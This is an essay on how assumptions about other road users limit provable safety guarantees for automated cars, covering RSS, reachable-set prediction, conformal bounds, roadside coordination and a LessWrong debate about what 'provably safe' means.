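The most direct remedy is to drop the traffic rules and plan for any movement that physics allows. Some physical limits are useful. Koschi and Althoff assume that above 7 m/s a car's maximum forward acceleration falls as its speed rises, because engine power is limited. Their maximum of 8 m/s² falls to 4 m/s² at 14 m/s and 2 m/s² at 28 m/s. This shortens the reachable set in front of the car but doesn't limit how far the car can move sideways.

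Suppose two cars, each 1.8 meters wide, approach each other in the middle of adjacent 3.5-meter lanes. The sideways gap between them is 1.7 meters. If the other driver can accelerate sideways at 8 m/s², that car can cross the gap in 0.65 seconds. In that time, two cars each traveling at 25 m/s come 33 meters closer together. Every oncoming car starts out farther away than that and so has time to get in the way, which means that under this assumption the ego vehicle could never use a two-lane road.

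In their survey *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022), Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues call it "too conservative and useless" to assume that every nearby driver wants to hit the ego vehicle, because in dense traffic the vehicle would probably have a collision every few seconds. They also reject the opposite assumption, that everyone else drives like a perfectly law-abiding robot, because it probably underestimates the risk.

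Planning only a short way ahead makes wide limits more practical, since reachable sets grow with time. Koschi and Althoff, in *SPOT*, an earlier version of their prediction tool, recommend the following procedure:

1. The software makes a long-range plan using an ordinary forecast of what others will probably do.
2. It takes the first part of this plan and adds a maneuver that brings the ego vehicle to a safe state, such as a stop.
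3. It checks the first part against the reachable sets of all other road users.
4. If the check succeeds, the ego vehicle drives that part while the software checks the next one. If a check fails, the ego vehicle carries out the safe maneuver that it has already verified.

Koschi and Althoff tried this with a BMW in a parking lot. The car drove at 2 m/s, and each plan ended in a stop within 1.6 seconds. They assumed that pedestrians could accelerate in any direction at up to 2 m/s², twice their default value. Accelerating at 2 m/s² for 1.6 seconds adds only 2.6 meters to a pedestrian's reach. When a pedestrian blocked the path, the car could not verify a new plan and stopped. It drove on a few seconds later, after the pedestrian had walked away.

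At a highway speed of 30 m/s, an ego vehicle braking at 8 m/s² needs 3.75 seconds to stop, and in that time a car with the same acceleration limit can reach any point within 56 meters of where it would otherwise have been. In their road tests, Koschi and Althoff planned three seconds ahead. When the ego vehicle was going too fast to stop within that time, they instead required its plan to end at a safe distance from other road users. This requirement brings back the assumption about how hard the car ahead can brake.

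The parking-lot test also used a weaker goal, passive safety, which requires the ego vehicle to be at rest if a collision occurs. Meeting this goal at low speed takes few assumptions. But a stopped car also counts as passively safe if another vehicle hits it at 100 km/h.

Another compromise is to estimate what a particular driver is likely to do and compute the reachable set from that. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Planning for Autonomous Forced Merging* (2024) replaces the full range of another vehicle's possible control inputs with an estimated range. If the estimate limits acceleration to 2 m/s² instead of 8, the radius of the set after three seconds is 9 meters instead of 36. The smaller set may leave enough room to merge, but the ego vehicle then relies on the driver staying within the estimate.

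### Dropping an assumption after a driver breaks it

The set-based prediction method in *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles* assumes that everyone obeys the traffic rules until it observes a violation, and then drops the broken rule for that driver.

In every planning cycle, Koschi and Althoff's software compares each road user's measured position and motion with the assumptions. It is fast enough for 50 cycles a second. If someone has exceeded a numerical bound, the software raises it for that person to the measured value plus a margin. For example, a driver measured braking at 9 m/s² gets a new limit of 9.5 m/s². If someone has broken a yes-or-no rule, such as the ban on reversing, the software switches that rule off.

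The software relaxes the lane rule in stages. It first assumes that a driver will stay in one lane. After one violation, it allows for the driver using neighboring lanes in the same direction, and after a second, lanes in the opposite direction. After a third, it drops the assumption that the driver will stay on the road. This also removes several restrictions that depend on that assumption, including those on priority and on merging too closely in front of the ego vehicle, leaving only the disc of positions allowed by the acceleration limit.

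The ego vehicle becomes more cautious only around the offender, so this restricts its driving very little as long as violations are rare. In March 2019, Koschi and Althoff recorded how often their software updated its assumptions during four drives on a 17 km route into Munich. The table gives the share of detected road users for whom the software updated each assumption. The same road user was probably counted many times, because the software makes a new prediction in every cycle.

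| Assumption | Share updated | Most extreme new value |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles accelerate or brake at no more than 8 m/s² | 0.03% | 15.1 m/s² |
| Motor vehicles stay below 1.2 times the speed limit | 0.21% | 3.4 times the limit |
| Motor vehicles do not reverse | 2.01% | – |
| Motor vehicles keep to permitted lanes and roads | 2.27% | – |
| Pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s | 5.83% | 6.8 m/s |
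| Pedestrians accelerate at no more than 1 m/s² | 6.91% | 7.4 m/s² |
| Cyclists keep to permitted lanes and roads | 31.07% | – |

Most of these updates were false alarms, which Koschi and Althoff attribute to measurement errors and to gaps in the map, such as a missing lane for a cyclist. The highest braking limit came from a reading of about 14.6 m/s², far more than an ordinary car's brakes can achieve. In one situation the software found no safe path because the map lacked both a lane for a cyclist beside the ego vehicle and the priority rule for an oncoming car. Such failures were few, but the researchers computed the paths afterward from the recordings because they did not yet have approval to let the car drive itself on public roads.

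A model that drops one rule at a time will raise the maximum speed it assumes for a driver doing 80 km/h in a 50 zone, but still assume that this driver will stop at the next red light. This is a weakness because someone who is drunk or fleeing the police is likely to break several rules. After the first violation, the model should treat further violations as more likely.

The software also has no separate rule for updating its assumption that vehicles behind the ego vehicle keep a safe distance. Tailgating alone does not make it drop this assumption, so the check does not cover the behavior that leads to the most common serious crash in Waymo's records, a hit from behind.

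### The delay between violation and detection

The software can stop assuming that another road user will follow a rule only after the violation has begun, and some violations begin very shortly before a collision. Speeding is easy to handle because the ego vehicle can usually measure an approaching car's speed well before it needs to react.

Red-light violations are harder to detect in time. The priority rule counts as broken when a car occupies an area where another road user has priority. In the earlier example, a driver runs a red light at 50 km/h, and the ego vehicle's path lies 5 meters beyond the stop line. If the protected area begins at the line, the other car reaches the ego vehicle's path 0.36 seconds after the violation, but the ego vehicle needs half a second to respond.

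The ego vehicle could instead check whether the driver can still stop. With braking at 6 m/s², the driver can no longer stop in time once they are 16 meters from the line, so the warning comes 1.15 seconds earlier. However, this check gives a false alarm whenever a driver brakes later and harder than that.

Crossing the center line is even worse. Suppose the two cars are again 1.7 meters apart sideways, and the oncoming driver starts drifting toward the center line at 1 m/s². The side of the oncoming car reaches the center line after 1.30 seconds and the ego vehicle's path after 1.84 seconds, so a check on its side gives about half a second of warning. A check on its midpoint detects the violation after 1.87 seconds, when the cars may already have touched.

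Hard braking poses a different difficulty, because the software may correct the limit too late. Suppose the ego vehicle is following at 30 m/s with the 39-meter gap required for a braking limit of 8 m/s², and the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s². The software adds its margin and raises the limit to 10.5 m/s², which requires a gap of 52 meters. The ego vehicle is then 13 meters too close and can only brake harder or swerve.

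### Losing trust gradually

Naumann and colleagues use violations as evidence about whether a driver is cooperating. Their software plans the movements of all nearby vehicles together, assuming that everybody cooperates and wants a safe and comfortable trip. It starts with a 50% probability that the other driver is cooperating. It checks once a second whether the joint plan's combined score for discomfort and perceived risk has risen by more than half. If it has, the software halves the probability that the driver is cooperating. Otherwise, it halves the probability that the driver is not.

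The ego vehicle needs more than 95% confidence to continue if its cautious alternative would soon require braking harder than 3 m/s². If confidence starts at 50%, it takes four good seconds in a row to pass that threshold, reaching 96.9%. One bad second then lowers it to 48.4%, and the ego vehicle needs another four good seconds to get back above 95%.

Naumann and colleagues simulated two cars meeting where the road narrows. When the other driver ignored the ego vehicle, the ego vehicle's trust in that driver fell, and it gave way early without braking sharply. But trust affects only how comfortably the ego vehicle drives. For safety, a separate RSS check runs 100 times a second and triggers an emergency response if the distance becomes too short. The model still relies on fixed limits, because the RSS check calculates its distances from what other drivers can physically and lawfully do.

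### Switching limits by context

Koopman and colleagues divide driving conditions into small domains, each with its own limits and its own proof. The vehicle estimates which domain it is in and switches limits as conditions change.

The domains can differ in size. Koopman and colleagues suggest a narrow one for driving at 54 to 56 mph on a flat, dry, divided highway, where a precise limit lets many cars follow more closely. Rare conditions can share a broad domain with cautious limits, since a vehicle will drive slowly on an icy hill whatever the exact slope. A defensive domain can stop the vehicle when it meets conditions outside all those planned for. Developers could start with a vehicle that stays below 20 km/h in varied conditions and add faster domains as they prove them.

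A domain is useful only if the vehicle can detect when it applies. Some of the evidence comes from sensors, maps and weather reports, and the vehicle may also have to test its own brakes now and then. Koopman and colleagues would combine this evidence with prior expectations, as in Bayesian statistics. The expected risk of a child running into the road is low in the middle of the night and higher when children are nearby. If a ball rolls into the street, the risk rises sharply, so the vehicle switches to a domain with a very low speed. After a World Cup match, the vehicle could expect more pedestrians to emerge from behind obstacles near the stadium.

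A proof does not help if the vehicle has chosen the wrong domain. Suppose two cars are traveling at 25 m/s, and the ego vehicle has chosen a domain in which it can brake at 0.6 g or more and the car ahead can brake at no more than 0.7 g. Koopman and colleagues calculate a gap of 27 meters for this domain. If the road under the ego vehicle is slippery and limits its braking to 0.4 g, the gap should have been 57 meters. In the worst case, the ego vehicle hits the other car at about 15 m/s (55 km/h).

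How often this happens depends on the estimates. Suppose that on cold days one stretch of road in 1,000 is icy, and that the ego vehicle's sensors detect 90% of icy stretches and give a false alarm on 1% of dry ones. After a clear reading, the probability of ice is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.1}{0.001 \times 0.1 + 0.999 \times 0.99} \approx 0.0001$$

or about one in 10,000. A vehicle that makes this judgment once an hour would drive onto ice with dry-road limits roughly every 10,000 hours. That is far more often than the one violation per ten million hours in the earlier example, although most of these mistakes would not lead to a crash.

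The advantage is that engineers can measure and reduce this error rate. They can also physically test a vehicle at the worst case of each domain. Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of switching between domains for future work.

The method works better for icy roads than for other drivers, because the ego vehicle can often detect bad weather before it matters, but a driver who is about to fall asleep looks much like any other until the car begins to drift.

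IEEE's recommended practice 3321-2024, which covers development, testing and deployment, includes approaches for updating assumptions as a scenario unfolds. For example, a developer could use one limit for how quickly a pedestrian on the sidewalk may start moving and a higher one once the pedestrian turns toward the road. Developers must still decide what evidence justifies a change.

### Replacing limits with probabilities

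Instead of assuming that drivers never brake harder than 8 m/s², a model can estimate how likely each level of braking is. The planning software then works with a chance constraint, a requirement that the probability of a collision stay below a chosen value:

$$\Pr(\text{collision}) \le \varepsilon$$

Suppose the software predicts where another car will be in two seconds, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 meters. If the ego vehicle leaves a margin of 3.5 meters, there is less than a 1% chance that the other car will be closer than predicted by more than that margin. Reducing the chance to one in 1,000 requires a margin of 4.6 meters, and reducing it to one in ten billion requires 9.5 meters.

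Six extra meters thus appear to make the ego vehicle 100 million times safer. That figure depends entirely on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve, in which large errors are extremely rare. If one driver in 10,000 does something the prediction leaves out, such as a U-turn, the real risk stays near one in 10,000, however small the calculated risk is. Risks also add up over a plan, so software that allows a 1% risk at each of eight moments can allow up to 8% for the whole plan.

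*Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles* puts the crash probability needed to outperform human drivers at around one in ten billion for every five seconds of driving, and notes that such small values are difficult to verify. That is about one crash in 14 million hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take about 42 million hours of driving without a crash.

In *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*, Althoff and Magdici object that probabilistic methods can estimate the risk of a maneuver but cannot prove that the maneuver is collision-free under given assumptions. Koopman and colleagues similarly keep probability distributions out of the RSS formulas because including them could destroy much of the benefit of having something provable.

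Engineers can combine the two approaches. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) pairs probabilistic planning with a backup that avoids other road users' reachable sets. These sets account for braking, acceleration and steering up to the model's limits, and they also cover the time between planning steps. But the method calculates the sets "while adhering to traffic rules", so the backup still relies on the structural assumptions.

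### Setting bounds from past errors

Conformal prediction avoids the bell curve by setting an error bound directly from a record of past mistakes. Suppose a developer has 199 recorded cases in which the software predicted a car's position two seconds ahead, each with a different driver. The developer sorts the errors from smallest to largest. With $n$ errors and an accepted failure rate of $\alpha$, the bound is the error at position

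$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a 5% failure rate, $k$ is 190. If the 190th error is 2.8 meters, the ego vehicle stays clear of everything within 2.8 meters of the predicted position.

If the next driver comes from the same traffic as the first 199, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 200. In 190 of those ranks, it is no larger than the bound, so the bound holds with a probability of at least 95%. This is true whatever the shape of the error distribution and however poor the predictions are, although worse predictions make the bound larger.

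But the method cannot guarantee anything about events rarer than those in the record. With 199 recorded errors, using the largest as the bound gives 99.5% coverage, and the method has no finite bound for 99.9%. Guaranteeing a failure rate of one in ten million requires at least 9,999,999 recorded errors. A thousand readings from the same car do not help much, because they are not independent.

The 95% is also an average over all drivers, so coverage can be much lower for the drivers who make the bound necessary. If one driver in 50 is drunk, and the bound holds for 96% of sober drivers but only 46% of drunk ones, overall coverage is still 95%.

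Coverage falls if future drivers do not resemble the recorded ones. Suppose the developer collected the errors by day, and the errors at night are 50% larger. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 95% bound then holds only 81% of the time at night. Coverage can also fall when a company moves its vehicles to another city.

The ego vehicle can itself cause such a change. If the 2.8-meter bound lets it merge into smaller gaps than before, the drivers behind it may brake in ways the recordings do not contain. The developer can record new errors and calculate a new bound, but the ego vehicle will then drive differently again.

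A simulation by Naumann and colleagues shows how a reaction can make a prediction wrong. Two automated cars approached a narrow stretch of road, and each predicted that the other would hold its speed. Each stopped to let the other through, so both predictions were wrong and neither car moved on. Recordings of cars that held their speed would not have revealed the problem.

A developer can also update the bound continuously, widening it after every miss and narrowing it slowly otherwise. In the long run, this can bring the share of misses back to the target. But the bound widens only after another road user has exceeded it, so the ego vehicle may be in danger before the update.

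### Sharing information between vehicles

Vehicles could also transmit their planned movements to each other. Zhao and colleagues note that errors in predicting behavior would disappear if all vehicles communicated, but they call this "often an ideal assumption". Wang and colleagues designed CoSafe, a roadside system, for traffic in which only some vehicles communicate.

Wang and colleagues tested it in simulation on 46 routes. Each route had two to eight automated vehicles on overlapping paths, along with ordinary vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Across seven driving systems, collisions fell by 92% on average, and failures to stop at signals disappeared. Deadlocks, in which vehicles wait for each other indefinitely, fell by 68%. The table shows what each part of the system contributes, using results for one driving system, TCP.

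| Setup | Collisions | Deadlocks |
|---|---|---|
| TCP alone | 21 | 4 |
| A separate safety system for each vehicle | 10 | 6 |
| CoSafe without data from the vehicles | 14 | 5 |
| CoSafe choosing each vehicle's path separately | 82 | 1 |
| Complete CoSafe | 2 | 1 |
| Complete CoSafe, messages half a second late | 6 | 3 |
| Complete CoSafe, 30% of messages lost | 3 | 2 |

Sharing data is not enough. When the roadside computer chose the path that looked best for each endangered vehicle individually, there were nearly four times as many collisions as with no safety system, because the new paths conflicted. Late messages also weakened the protection, because the traffic had changed by the time the instructions arrived.

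The complete system is fast enough to keep up with the seven driving systems. A cycle in which it intervenes takes about 80 milliseconds on average, while the fastest driving system needs 169 milliseconds to plan. Its warnings missed some violations; on average, it intervened before 94% of those that occurred when the vehicles drove without it.

Unconnected drivers can still benefit from this system, because the roadside sensors and the automated vehicles may detect them around corners. In the earlier red-light example, a building hid the offending car until it was 10 meters from the stop line, and the ego vehicle hit it at 29 km/h. A roadside sensor that detected the car 16 meters from the line could have given the ego vehicle just enough time to stop, if its message had arrived without delay.

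The computer cannot direct an unconnected driver, so it treats the driver's forecast path as a moving obstacle with a safety margin. It then discards every path for an automated vehicle that would touch that obstacle. If the driver suddenly turns or brakes, the forecast is wrong until the next cycle. The simulation uses time steps of a quarter of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 3.5 meters. Adding a message delay of half a second brings the distance to more than 10 meters.

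Wang and colleagues chose a benchmark built around conflicts between automated vehicles, so the results provide little evidence about lawless human drivers. Koopman and colleagues would give messages from outside the vehicle less authority than CoSafe does. In their scheme, a report of ice or hard braking ahead only makes a more cautious domain more likely, so a false or missing message does not directly decide how the vehicle drives. In CoSafe, a vehicle that receives no instruction follows its own plan, including its assumptions about other drivers.

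## Is a guarantee that depends on other people's behavior worth having?

A conditional guarantee can rule out crashes that the ego vehicle's decisions would cause, but it does not limit deaths in crashes that others cause. People disagree about whether a car with such a guarantee should be called provably safe. The clearest exchange on this took place on LessWrong, a forum where the risks of AI are a major topic.

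### The LessWrong exchange

David Manheim (2024) wrote *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* in reply to critics of "provably safe AI", a research program that seeks mathematical guarantees for AI systems. The critics doubted that proofs could help with systems that act in the physical world, among people. Manheim answered with the example of a car built in three layers:

1. The car's software runs on a small operating-system core that engineers have proved free of certain faults, such as deadlocks.
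2. Its sensors have known failure rates, which engineers estimate as they do for other hardware.
3. Its driving obeys RSS. A neural network may do the driving, but simpler, verified code blocks any command that would break the rules.

Manheim claims only that a car with such a guarantee would not cause accidents. People call a driver safe for driving defensively, even though someone else could still crash into them, and Manheim applies the same standard to machines.

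The original post went further, stating that if other cars follow the law, or all cars abide by the rules, they "will only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect." Oliver Habryka called this "a total misrepresentation" of RSS. A car with correct sensors could still crash if the road is more slippery than the car estimates, the software misreads the layout of the road, or an obstruction forces cars to leave the road for a few meters. Habryka accepted that the RSS paper contains valid proofs, but only about "an extremely simplified toy world". He objected that the post skipped the hard step of transferring those results to real roads.

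Habryka also wrote, wrongly, that RSS does not mention pedestrians. Martin Randall, another participant, pointed out that Mobileye's summary of the fourth rule discusses children near a school. The paper also sets rules for pedestrians. When Manheim referred Habryka to it, Habryka objected that its proof assumes pedestrians follow RSS too. This is a better objection and a fair criticism of the original sentence, which mentioned only cars, although the utopia theorem requires every road user to comply.

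Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out, other illegal acts, meteors and lightning.

The title changed because of a comment by Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, who argued that nobody can prove safety in an open world, where new kinds of things keep appearing. A car must estimate its uncertainty so that it can drive cautiously when that uncertainty is high. Dietterich considers this problem solved for situations like those in the training data. For anything new, the car must first detect that it is new, and no one can guarantee that its internal representation of the scene will separate the unfamiliar from the familiar. Predicting how others will move presents the same problem, since the road also contains toddlers, deer, kangaroos and riders of new kinds of vehicles.

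Manheim agreed with this as a general claim but denied that it affects the narrower task of building a car that does not cause accidents. Dietterich then proposed the name "provable safety modulo assumptions" and suggested measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. Manheim added "modulo assumptions" to the title.

Dietterich's argument weakens the narrow claim more than Manheim acknowledges. Suppose the ego vehicle misclassifies an electric scooter as a pedestrian and assumes a top speed of 2 m/s when the scooter is moving at 7 m/s. If they collide, the rider may have done nothing wrong, and the ego vehicle would have caused the accident even though its planning software followed every rule it had.

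### What it means not to cause an accident

The claim that a car will never cause an accident is easier to defend than the claim that it will never have one, but it is less informative. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define a road user as responsible for an accident if they broke the rules on proper response. If "cause" means "be responsible for", a car that always responds properly never causes an accident, by definition. The more informative parts of RSS are the results that its duties do not conflict and that, when everyone can see everyone else, two road users can collide only if at least one of them broke the rules.

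The claim is therefore useful only to the extent that this definition matches what people ordinarily mean by causing an accident. In an article for Mobileye, Amnon Shashua challenged critics to find a crash where the blame under RSS differs from common sense. He had found none among 37 scenarios that cover 99.4% of the 6 million American crashes in a federal study. This is modest evidence, because broad scenarios leave out details that often decide blame, such as whether a driver had seen children playing nearby, and because Mobileye was checking its own model.

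Hasuo distinguishes the theorem that the RSS rules prevent collisions under the assumptions from the informal argument that a car following them behaves responsibly. The argument is informal because the five common-sense principles have no exact definition.

Habryka suspected that RSS would let a car drive very recklessly among pedestrians if its assumptions about them were wrong. A simplified example supports this. The ego vehicle is about to pass a parked van 1.5 meters from its path, and a pedestrian may be hidden in front of the van. RSS lets the ego vehicle assume that hidden pedestrians move no faster than some limit. The table gives the highest speed at which the ego vehicle can always either stop before it reaches the pedestrian's path or get there first, if it responds within 0.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s².

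| Assumed top speed of a hidden pedestrian | Highest speed for the ego vehicle |
|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 58 km/h |
| 1.8 m/s | 19 km/h |
| 3 m/s | It cannot pass |

Designers who assume that a child moves at no more than 1 m/s can prove that 58 km/h is safe. But a child running at 3 m/s reaches the ego vehicle's path in half a second, before the vehicle starts braking. If the vehicle is 8 meters away when the child appears, it hits the child at full speed even though it followed every rule of the model.

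Manheim replied by quoting the paper's requirement that a car be able to respond and stay at least 50 centimeters from a pedestrian. Manheim added that some pedestrians will always be able to jump in front of a careful driver, but that fault in such cases is "pretty clear". Fault is less clear near a school, where German courts require drivers to be ready for children who suddenly enter the road. A German court could find the ego vehicle at fault when it is not at fault under the model.

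### The case for conditional guarantees

Manheim argues that an unconditional guarantee is impossible. To ensure no harm in any situation involving it, a system would need enough power to control everyone else. The boxed-in car on the highway, for example, could be absolutely safe only if it controlled the neighboring drivers.

Within its conditions, the proof rules out a class of planning errors that testing can easily miss. In Shashua's example, an aggressive merge looks harmless at the time but makes the car behind brake and swerve into a third car. RSS has the ego vehicle check a condition based on current positions and speeds instead of predicting what might happen later. As long as the condition holds, a safe response is available.

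The guarantee can also work when nobody can analyze the main driving software. Hasuo describes a simplex architecture, in which a complex controller, such as a neural network, drives most of the time while a simple monitor checks the RSS distances. When a distance is about to become unsafe, the monitor hands control to a second, simpler controller that carries out the proper response. It can hand control back once the distance is safe again. Engineers need to verify only the monitor and the simple controller, but in scenarios that no proven rule covers, the complex controller drives without a guarantee.

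One LessWrong commenter doubted that such a gate could work, arguing that it would either restrict the car so much that it drove badly or let through actions that nobody had proved safe. Manheim answered that most of the rules come down to simple checks on distance, priority and speed. The exception is the fifth rule, on avoiding accidents that others would cause. Manheim correctly noted that a guarantee about fault does not need this rule, but leaving it out removes the protection that matters most when another driver breaks an assumption.

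Explicit assumptions can also be tested. Strauss and Mitsch translated their verified model into Python code while preserving the safety proof. They also derived monitors from the model, which measure how closely a simulated car's motion agrees with it. When a test of unverified code ends in a collision, they can take the counterexample back to the formal model and look for the faulty premise there. This partly answers Habryka, because it lets engineers measure the gap between the toy world and the real one, although Strauss and Mitsch measured it only against a simulator.

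The same method helps after a real crash. Suppose the ego vehicle hits the car ahead even though its records show that it responded properly. By the car-following theorem, the car ahead should then have broken one of its two limits. If the records show that the car ahead braked at 9.4 m/s², engineers know which limit to reconsider. If they show that it braked at only 7 m/s², a sensor or the model was probably wrong. A neural network trained on examples to keep its distance would give engineers no such list of assumptions to check.

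### The case against

Much of the harm may come from behavior that the proof excludes. More than half of the serious crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars are hits from behind, which the car-following theorem does not cover. The share of harm from such behavior is likely to grow as planning improves. Suppose human drivers cause half of the fatal crashes they are involved in. A car that never made a planning error would avoid that half, and every remaining death would result from somebody else's behavior.

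Waymo's cars avoid many crashes that others start, which is evidence of good sensors and quick, skillful reactions. The two theorems don't explain this success, because their assumptions have already failed in those situations. A developer who concentrated on the proof could neglect sensors and reactions without weakening the guarantee.

The other objection is that the words "provably safe" make it easy to forget the condition. Even Manheim, a careful defender of conditional guarantees, slipped in a post about their limits and wrote "have" where only "cause" was defensible. Shashua's article describes the aim as software that "never causes accidents", which a hurried reader could take to mean a car that never has any. Another commenter regretted that "provable safety modulo assumptions" is not catchy, and preferred "guarantee". That may be the better word, since shoppers already expect a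 guarantee to come with conditions.

Money may also influence how people use the term. A participant in the LessWrong discussion quoted a Mobileye document that proposed a "safety seal", partly to protect carmakers from "unreasonable and unwarranted liability". Shashua denies that RSS is meant to make manufacturers immune. Hasuo presents a clear boundary of liability as a benefit, because unpredictable claims discourage companies from deploying automated cars. None of this affects the mathematics, but a company that pays less when others are at fault has a reason to prefer mild assumptions about what others will do. That is a reason to let regulators choose the parameter values, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want.

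### Adding up the risk

Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different parts of the same sum. Let $R_{\text{in}}$ be the number of deaths per hour of driving while the assumptions hold, $\lambda$ the number of violations the ego vehicle meets per hour, and $q$ the probability that a violation leads to a death. If violations take up very little of the driving time, the total is

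$$R = R_{\text{in}} + \lambda q$$

A proof of safe planning reduces $R_{\text{in}}$, but sensor and brake failures also contribute to it. The proof does not give a value for $\lambda$ or $q$.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ego vehicle meets a violation once in 1,000 hours and that one violation in 10,000 kills somebody. Then $\lambda q$ is one death per 10 million hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for one per billion hours, so this term alone is 100 times their target. It is still only a tenth of their figure for human drivers, which is one death per million hours.

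Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derive their target from the human fatality rate, which includes deaths no matter who was at fault. But they state the target as the probability that the automated vehicle makes an unsafe decision that leads to a death. A car could meet this target and still be involved in a death every 10 million hours because of other people's violations.

Shashua's claim that safety can improve 1,000-fold likewise covers only collisions that a properly engineered car causes. A comparable figure for humans would include only deaths that the driver in question caused. If those were half of all deaths, or one per 2 million hours, reaching the target would be a 500-fold improvement.

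Once $R_{\text{in}}$ meets the target, further work would help more by reducing $q$. Halving $q$, for instance through better evasive maneuvers, lowers the sum by almost half, while reducing $R_{\text{in}}$ to zero lowers it by only 1%.

It also shows how a developer could make a car look safer than it is. If the developer lowers the assumed braking limit so that the ego vehicle can follow more closely, $R_{\text{in}}$ hardly changes, but $\lambda$ rises because more drivers now exceed the limit. $R_{\text{in}}$ alone therefore doesn't reflect the added danger.

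A single average for $q$ can also be misleading, because violations differ greatly. The next table splits the second term into three kinds of violation, again with invented numbers.

| Violation | How often the ego vehicle meets it | Chance of a death each time | Resulting deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver follows too closely | Once an hour | 1 in a billion | One per billion hours |
| A driver runs a red light | Once in 1,000 hours | 1 in 100,000 | One per 100 million hours |
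| A driver comes the wrong way | Once in a million hours | 1 in 10 | One per 10 million hours |

The rarest violation accounts for 90% of the deaths. A developer could measure tailgating very precisely and still know almost nothing about the total.

Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) made a more detailed calculation of this kind in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*. Their model treats a drive as a random sequence of eight states, defined by whether the car is at an intersection, whether it is going faster than 15 m/s and whether a hazard requires it to brake. They used recordings of human traffic to estimate how often cars move between these states, and then varied how often the automated system fails to respond properly to a hazard.

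In the researchers' model, a system that overlooks one hazard in 1,000 has about a 0.1% probability of a serious accident over 9,100 hours. If the system perceives everything correctly but sometimes makes bad driving decisions, the probability is 1.2% at the higher of two assumed failure rates. The researchers chose these failure rates instead of measuring them, so the results indicate which faults matter most but are not forecasts for any real car.

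Popov and colleagues' model produces no accidents when perception and decisions are perfect, because it leaves out accidents that even perfect automation could not avoid, as they point out in a footnote. Those accidents belong to $\lambda q$, the term that conditional guarantees omit, so even a study of the total risk leaves out part of that term.

The probability that a detected hazard still ends in an accident is also hard to determine. Popov and colleagues say that it might be impossible to measure accurately, and they try a range of values. In principle, a developer could estimate it by counting how many detected hazards led to accidents and how many did not. But Popov and colleagues acknowledge that by the time a fleet has driven enough to make this estimate precise, the same data will give its overall accident rate even more precisely. The breakdown is therefore most useful before a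 car goes into service, when designers must decide how reliable each part needs to be.

### What a full statement of the guarantee would contain

An honest statement of the guarantee would give the assumptions, how often people break them, and what the car does when that happens. The example below is for the car-following theorem. Its traffic figures are invented, but the last row uses the earlier worked example, in which the ego vehicle follows at 30 m/s (108 km/h) with a gap of 39 meters.

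| Part of the statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Guarantee | The car will not run into the vehicle ahead |
| Where it applies | Dry, level, divided highways, at speeds up to 108 km/h |
| Assumptions about others | The vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and does not reverse, and nobody moves into the gap |
| Assumptions about the car | It measures distance and speed correctly, responds within 0.5 seconds and can brake at 8 m/s² |
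| Measured violations | No braking above 8 m/s² in 30,000 hours, so less than one case per 10,000 hours with 95% confidence; one vehicle per hour moves into the gap |
| Behavior outside the assumptions | The car brakes at 8 m/s². It still stops in time if the vehicle ahead brakes at 12 m/s², but hits it at about 87 km/h if that vehicle stops dead |

The row on violations needs the most care, and it should state how many hours the developer recorded and in what conditions. In this example, the hard-braking rate is reassuring, but another driver breaks the gap assumption every hour. A reader who saw only the guarantee and the braking limit would not suspect that.

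In the case in the last row, a developer must settle questions that the proof leaves open, and people who favor RSS disagree about the answers. Shashua writes that the car may break traffic law to escape a collision, for example by crossing a solid line, but may not cause a second collision to avoid the first, even if the second would be milder, because the car cannot judge severity reliably. There may be a baby in the back seat of the other vehicle, for example. Manheim hopes that a car facing a speeding oncoming vehicle would move aside even if it then hit a stationary object or a different car, as long as this reduced the damage. Shashua notes that society could add such a rule to RSS and assign responsibility for the whole chain of events to whoever started it. Passengers and people in the next lane have an interest in knowing which policy a car follows.

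The statement would also need a date and someone responsible for keeping it current. Dietterich, drawing on Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, argues that an organization must actively maintain safety by watching for near misses, finding their causes and updating the design. The greatest threat is often a budget cut or the loss of the staff who do this work. If nobody keeps counting violations, the proof stays valid, but the violation rates printed beside it gradually become outdated.
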